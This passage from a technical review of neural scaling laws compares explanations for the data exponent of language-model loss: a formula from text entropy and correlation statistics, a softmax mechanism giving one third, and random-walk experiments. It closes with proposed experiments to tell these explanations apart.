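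One plausible candidate for such a change comes from a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The comment cites public remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about one of the 2026 models. This account fits the timing, but the published losses are not enough to confirm it because OpenAI did not release the data and model sizes behind each point.

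The measurement may have changed too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. If a tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens and total loss stays the same, loss per token rises by 11%. The held-out sample is also small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts that such problems explain the overall pattern, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same and later models score much better.

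Another objection is that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 openly available reasoning models on code, web text and other material, corrected for tokenizers. The three sets of scores were strongly correlated, so testing on code rather than other text probably matters little for comparisons among those models. This is less certain for OpenAI's models. Even with a perfectly comparable test, the points would still differ in $N$, $D$ and training method. To extract a data exponent, OpenAI would have to train one kind of model at several sample sizes and publish the results.

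## Explanations of the language-model exponent

When the fit includes a floor, language models have data exponents of roughly 0.3 to 0.6, and no classical theorem predicts these values. Kernel and rare-item models allow any exponent below one. Predicting a specific exponent from them requires measuring how fast feature strengths or item frequencies fall, which is hard for the features a transformer uses. In 2026, researchers proposed two competing explanations, a formula based on two measurable statistics of text and a mechanism that gives 1/3 for almost any text. Others found power-law curves on data that contain no power law.

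### An exponent from two statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that a longer context makes the next token easier to predict. Let $H_t$ be the log loss of an ideal predictor that sees only the previous $t$ tokens. They assume that it approaches its limit as a power law:

$$H_t-H_\infty\propto t^{-g}.$$

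Their other assumption is that the strongest correlation between tokens $t$ places apart falls as $t^{-h}$. This correlation is measured by the largest singular value of a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Each entry is the difference between how often the two tokens occur at that distance and how often they would do so by chance.

A learner with $n$ training tokens has to estimate these differences from the sample. Each estimate is an average over about $n$ places in the text, so it is off by about $1/\sqrt n$, and weaker correlations disappear in the noise. The strongest correlation at distance $t$ becomes visible when $t^{-h}$ exceeds about $1/\sqrt n$, which requires about $t^{2h}$ tokens. The usable context is therefore

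$$t^*(n)\propto n^{1/(2h)}.$$

If the model predicts well from the tokens within this distance and ignores the rest, its loss is about $H_{t^*}$. Its excess loss is then proportional to $t^*(n)^{-g}$, or

$$n^{-g/(2h)}.$$

The derivation contains a classical root-$n$ rate, since detecting a correlation of strength $c$ takes about $1/c^2$ tokens, just as detecting a coin's bias of that size takes about $1/c^2$ flips. The loss falls slowly because there are always fainter correlations further back in the text. With $g=0.325$ and $h=0.88$, the values for one of the corpora, doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much data and removes only a fifth of the excess loss.

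The model must also learn to use the correlations it can detect. If the loss from poor use of the available context falls as $n^{-\delta}$, the overall exponent is the smaller of $\delta$ and $g/(2h)$. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods and shallow networks to have a small $\delta$, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length. They concede that a learner might use distant tokens before any pair correlation is detectable. On some artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks do better than the formula predicts, so $g/(2h)$ is not a limit on every learner.

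### Tests on two small corpora

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured the correlations directly by counting. They could not measure the entropies this way because most long contexts never recur, so they used the losses of trained models as upper bounds. Several kinds of model gave the same curve of loss against context length, including Mamba, which does not use attention, and a counting method. This suggests that $g$ is a property of the text.

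They then trained transformers on samples of different sizes and fitted the exponent of the overall loss.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $g$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent $h$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent $g/(2h)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest samples | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
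| Measured, all samples in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is impressive for a formula with no parameter fitted to the learning curves. For WikiText, however, the formula's inputs come from few data points. The value of $g$ is based on three context lengths, and that of $h$ on six distances up to 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations follow a different power law.

The theory also predicts the learning curve for each context length $t$. Dividing the sample size by $t^{2h}$ and multiplying the loss by $t^g$ should make the curves for all $t$ coincide. They nearly do, and for most models the match gets visibly worse when $h$ moves outside its measured range. The exception is a Llama-style model on TinyStories, whose curves match best when $h$ is about 0.65. That value would predict an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall curve is compatible with 0.185.

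These fits use total loss, without subtracting a floor. The comparison between theory and measurement is still valid, because if the loss equals $H_{t^*(n)}$, its logarithmic slope in $n$ is the slope of $H_t$ in $t$ divided by $2h$, whatever the floor is. But 0.185 and 0.141 are apparent exponents, so they are not directly comparable with exponents of excess loss. They would correspond to a true exponent of 1/3 if the excess made up 56% of the loss on TinyStories and 42% on WikiText. Neither share is implausible, since the refitted Chinchilla curve also has an apparent exponent of 0.14 at a billion tokens.

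The floor also complicates the test of $\delta$. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues found that the loss approached its limit faster than $n^{-0.185}$, as the theory requires. But in this test they did subtract a floor for each context length, which raises the fitted exponents, so a fair comparison would need to include a floor for both rates.

### Longer contexts

Even in the largest samples, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens. If the TinyStories power laws continued unchanged, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much data.

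Two studies of longer contexts provide evidence on whether the entropy keeps falling as a power law. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured how much information one window of text carries about the next window of the same length. In books and scientific papers, this information grew as a power of the window length over three orders of magnitude, with exponents between 0.56 and 0.66. If the entropy falls toward its floor as $t^{-g}$, as Cagnetta and colleagues assume, the floor cancels out and summing the remaining terms gives an exponent of $1-g$, which puts $g$ between 0.34 and 0.44. With $h$ at about 0.9, the data exponent would be between 0.19 and 0.24, which is higher than the values for the two small corpora but below 1/3.

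*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) found, in contrast, that the gain from each additional token of context fell approximately as one over its distance. Across ten corpora from six language families, the mean power was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If this gain is the drop in $H_t$ per token, the power should equal $1+g$, so $g$ and the data exponent would both be close to zero. A decay of exactly one over distance cannot continue forever, because the total gain would exceed the entropy of the text. The evidence therefore supports a power law well beyond a few tens of tokens, but the value of $g$ at those distances is unsettled.

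### How softmax can produce one third

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow curve to optimization. Language models produce probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the model's scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. To give nearly all the probability to one token, the model must score that token much higher than the others, and this difference takes a long time to grow during training.

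A simplified case with two leading candidates shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the model already ranks them correctly, and only a common multiplier $\kappa$ on the scores still has to grow. If the correct token leads by $u$ before multiplication, the log loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\kappa u})$. At $\kappa=10$, this is 0.69 for a tie but only 0.00005 for a lead of 1, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from near ties. If the leads have density $\rho$ close to zero, the average loss is about

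$$\rho\int_0^\infty\ln(1+e^{-\kappa u})\,du=\frac{\pi^2\rho}{12\,\kappa}.$$

The slope of this loss is proportional to $1/\kappa^2$, and gradient descent increases $\kappa$ at a speed proportional to the slope:

$$\frac{d\kappa}{d\tau}\propto\frac1{\kappa^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa\propto\tau^{1/3}\quad\text{and}\quad \text{loss}\propto\tau^{-1/3}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. In a single pass over the data with a constant learning rate and batch size, $\tau$ is proportional to the number of tokens.

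This calculation uses the expected loss, as if every step saw unlimited data, so it leaves out sampling noise. Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation includes sampling noise but no optimizer. The classical $p/(2n)$ formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. In the softmax case, the bottom is so far away that training spends its time on a slope that keeps getting flatter. The $1/3$ law ends once $\kappa$ comes close to its target, where the loss is bowl-shaped and falls exponentially, and the law never applies if the target probabilities are fairly even.

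A solvable model shows how much this kind of training can slow learning. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) analyses a one-layer softmax classifier that sees each example once and learns from a teacher's error-free labels. At a constant learning rate, both its log loss and its misclassification rate fall with exponent 1/3. In the physicists' calculations, perceptrons that fit all their data learn a similar task at a rate of $N/n$. The slow rate therefore comes from the training procedure, since the examples contain enough information for a faster one. Kühn and colleagues note that a 1994 analysis had already found an exponent of 1/3 for the standard perceptron rule applied to one example at a time.

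The exponent depends on the data more than the word "universal" suggests, because the derivation requires a nonzero density of near ties. The same steps would give a loss of order $\tau^{-1/2}$ if the density vanished in proportion to $u$, and $\tau^{-1/5}$ if it grew as $u^{-1/2}$ near zero. The share of near ties therefore affects the exponent, much as it does under the Tsybakov condition, while other details of the data change only the constant.

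### Evidence from trained language models

Liu and colleagues checked whether language is peaked enough for the mechanism to apply. They took the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token. Random Gaussian scores would need a standard deviation of at least 6.87 to produce an entropy that low, which is above the value of about 4.55 where the peaked regime begins in their model. They also measured the losses of Pythia checkpoints on web text and fitted them with a power of $\tau$ plus a constant. The exponents were close to 1/3, and the curves for different model sizes coincided after they subtracted the constants.

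The output scores of the Pythia models grew at about the predicted rate for a while and then stopped, but the loss kept falling as before, which does not fit the simple derivation. Liu and colleagues attribute the later fall in loss to changes in the direction of the weights. They have simulations of this but no derivation.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, place the bottleneck in the attention heads instead of the output layer, where the original theory had put it. Attention heads also use softmax, to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. In a small model with one softmax in the middle and another at the output, either softmax was enough to produce the exponent of 1/3. In Pythia, the scores of some attention heads kept growing at close to the predicted rate late in training, while the output layer's scores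 did not. The paper also reports nonzero densities of near ties. This repairs the theory, but attention is harder to analyse than the output layer.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) generalized the result into the hypothesis that the exponent is fixed at 1/3 and that data and architecture change only the coefficients. They fitted three families of models, once with the exponent fixed and once with it free.

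| Models | Measurements | Left out of the fit | Free exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (in $\tau$) | 13 checkpoints for each of four models | the first one or two checkpoints | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla (in tokens) | 245 runs | 10 runs with the least data | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer (in tokens) | 404 runs | 80 runs with the highest loss | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The exponents for the three model families are notably close, given that different groups built them. But the margins of error are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the choice of omitted runs were fixed. For Chinchilla and Farseer, Liu and Gore chose the number of runs to omit by minimizing the standard errors of the fit. Their argument that the omitted runs had not yet reached the regime the theory describes is reasonable, but omitting runs on that basis makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted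 the same Chinchilla runs separately for each model size and found a much wider range of exponents. In their own four-layer transformers, trained on web text, the exponent averaged 0.55 with one common set of rules for scaling the weights and 0.36 with another.

Even if the exponent in $\tau$ is exactly 1/3, the exponent in tokens depends on the training recipe. Liu and Gore note that developers tend to use larger batches for larger datasets and to raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. If the batch size grew as $\sqrt n$, $\tau$ would grow as $n^{3/4}$ and the loss would fall as $n^{-1/4}$.

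Liu and Gore conclude that pretraining may be limited by the number of steps rather than the supply of data. No single-pass experiment can establish this, because steps and tokens increase together. Evidence from training on repeated text, including the experiments in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, is mostly against their conclusion. Cagnetta and colleagues let their models go over the same text at least eight times and chose the number of passes that gave the lowest loss, but the loss still depended on the number of distinct tokens. Liu and Gore allow for this by requiring a dataset with enough quality and diversity, but they do not say how large it must be.

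### Random walks on graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues' random walks pose a different challenge to accounts that start from power laws in text. The walks take place on a network of 8,192 points, where every pair is equally likely to be linked. Each point has about 13 links, so the walk visits all points about equally often, and the correlation between steps decays exponentially. The data have no Zipf distribution, no power-law spectrum and no long-range correlations. The learning curves still followed power laws, which fit them with a mean squared error 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential fits.

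| Training sequences | Power law in the data | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random links, 1,000 points | none | 0.68 |
| Random links, 8,192 points | none | 0.75 |
| A few highly connected points, 8,192 in all | links per point | 0.74 |
| Random links, 50,000 points | none | 1.36 |
| Bigram model of English | token and pair frequencies | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | not measured | 0.47 |
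| Output of a two-layer transformer | not measured | 0.46 |
| Web text | token and pair frequencies | 0.41 |

A power law in the data is therefore not necessary for a power law in the loss. By itself this is not surprising, since classical methods such as counting transitions have power-law curves on quite ordinary data. With $E$ links and $V$ points, the counting learner's excess log loss for large samples is

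$$\frac{2E-V}{2D},$$

which is the classical $p/(2n)$. A point with 13 links has 12 free probabilities, and adding these up over all points gives $p=2E-V$. For the network of 8,192 points, $p$ is about 98,000.

The transformers had an exponent of 0.75 instead of one, and power laws in the data do not seem to be the reason. Barkeshli and colleagues also built a network of the same size in which the number of links per point follows a power law, and the exponent hardly changed. They suggest that power laws might instead arise in a model's internal activations during training, but nobody has checked this for these transformers.

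The exponent of 1.36 is a reason not to read too much into any of these numbers. It is steeper than counting allows, perhaps because the measurements cover a transitional stretch, as in regression just above $n=p$. The transformer may also have used the fact that all the links from a point are equally likely. A learner that uses this fact only has to find which links exist, and its error can fall exponentially. When Barkeshli and colleagues made the links unequal, the exponent on this network dropped to 0.85.

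None of this refutes Cagnetta and colleagues' account of real text. In a random walk, only the current point helps predict the next one, so longer context adds nothing and their formula does not apply. The lower half of the table gives their general approach some support, because the exponent falls as the sequences become more like natural language, but the last few differences are small compared with the variation between model sizes.

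The random walks do not follow the $1/3$ law either, possibly because their targets are not peaked enough, since about 13 next points are equally likely. However, *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* argues that the random-graph results cannot explain exponents as small as those of large language models.

### Different regimes and possible experiments

The measurements behind these predictions differ in almost every respect. If the predictions are taken at face value, halving the excess loss takes 8 times as much data at an exponent of 1/3, 42 times at 0.185 and 136 times at 0.141.

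| | Cagnetta and colleagues | Liu and Gore | Barkeshli and colleagues, random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the data | small corpora, 8 to 64 passes | close to a single pass | single pass |
| Source of the excess loss | correlations hidden by sampling noise | vanishing softmax gradients | no mechanism proposed |
| Floor in the main fit | no | yes | yes |
| Exponent | 0.141 and 0.185 | 1/3 | 0.68 to 1.36 |

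Liu and Gore suggest that text statistics govern early training, when the model's predictions are still fairly flat, and that softmax governs later training. This does not quite fit Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, because each point on their curves is a separate model, trained until more passes over the data stopped helping. The samples were small, but the training was not at an early stage. The missing floor may explain more of the disagreement.

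The easiest test would be to refit Cagnetta and colleagues' existing curves with a floor, for both context length and sample size. If the corrected exponents still differed between the two corpora and still agreed with $g/(2h)$, the evidence for the theory would be considerably stronger. If both exponents were near 1/3, the present numbers would no longer be evidence against the fixed exponent.

Training the same model on every combination of several corpus sizes and training lengths could separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of data. If steps are the limit, runs of equal length should reach nearly the same loss whether the text repeats or not. If hidden correlations are the limit, extra steps on the same text should soon stop lowering the loss, and only new text should lower it further.

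Cutting a corpus into blocks of 16 tokens and shuffling the blocks would test the role of long-range correlations, because it preserves most short-range statistics but destroys correlations over longer distances. On Cagnetta and colleagues' account, the learning curve should follow the original until the usable context reaches about 16 tokens, then settle quickly at a higher floor. On the softmax account, the floor could also be higher, but the excess above it should keep falling with exponent 1/3 as long as the predictions remain peaked.

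Researchers could test these explanations by changing the learning-rate schedule instead of the text. In Kühn and colleagues' model, a learning rate that decays as $n^{-1/2}$ raises the exponent of the misclassification rate from 0.33 to 0.42 and lowers that of the log loss from 0.33 to 0.17. Theories based only on the statistics of the data do not explain why the two exponents would move in opposite directions. The experiment would be easiest to interpret on an artificial task with one correct answer per input, because in ordinary text several next tokens may be equally reasonable.
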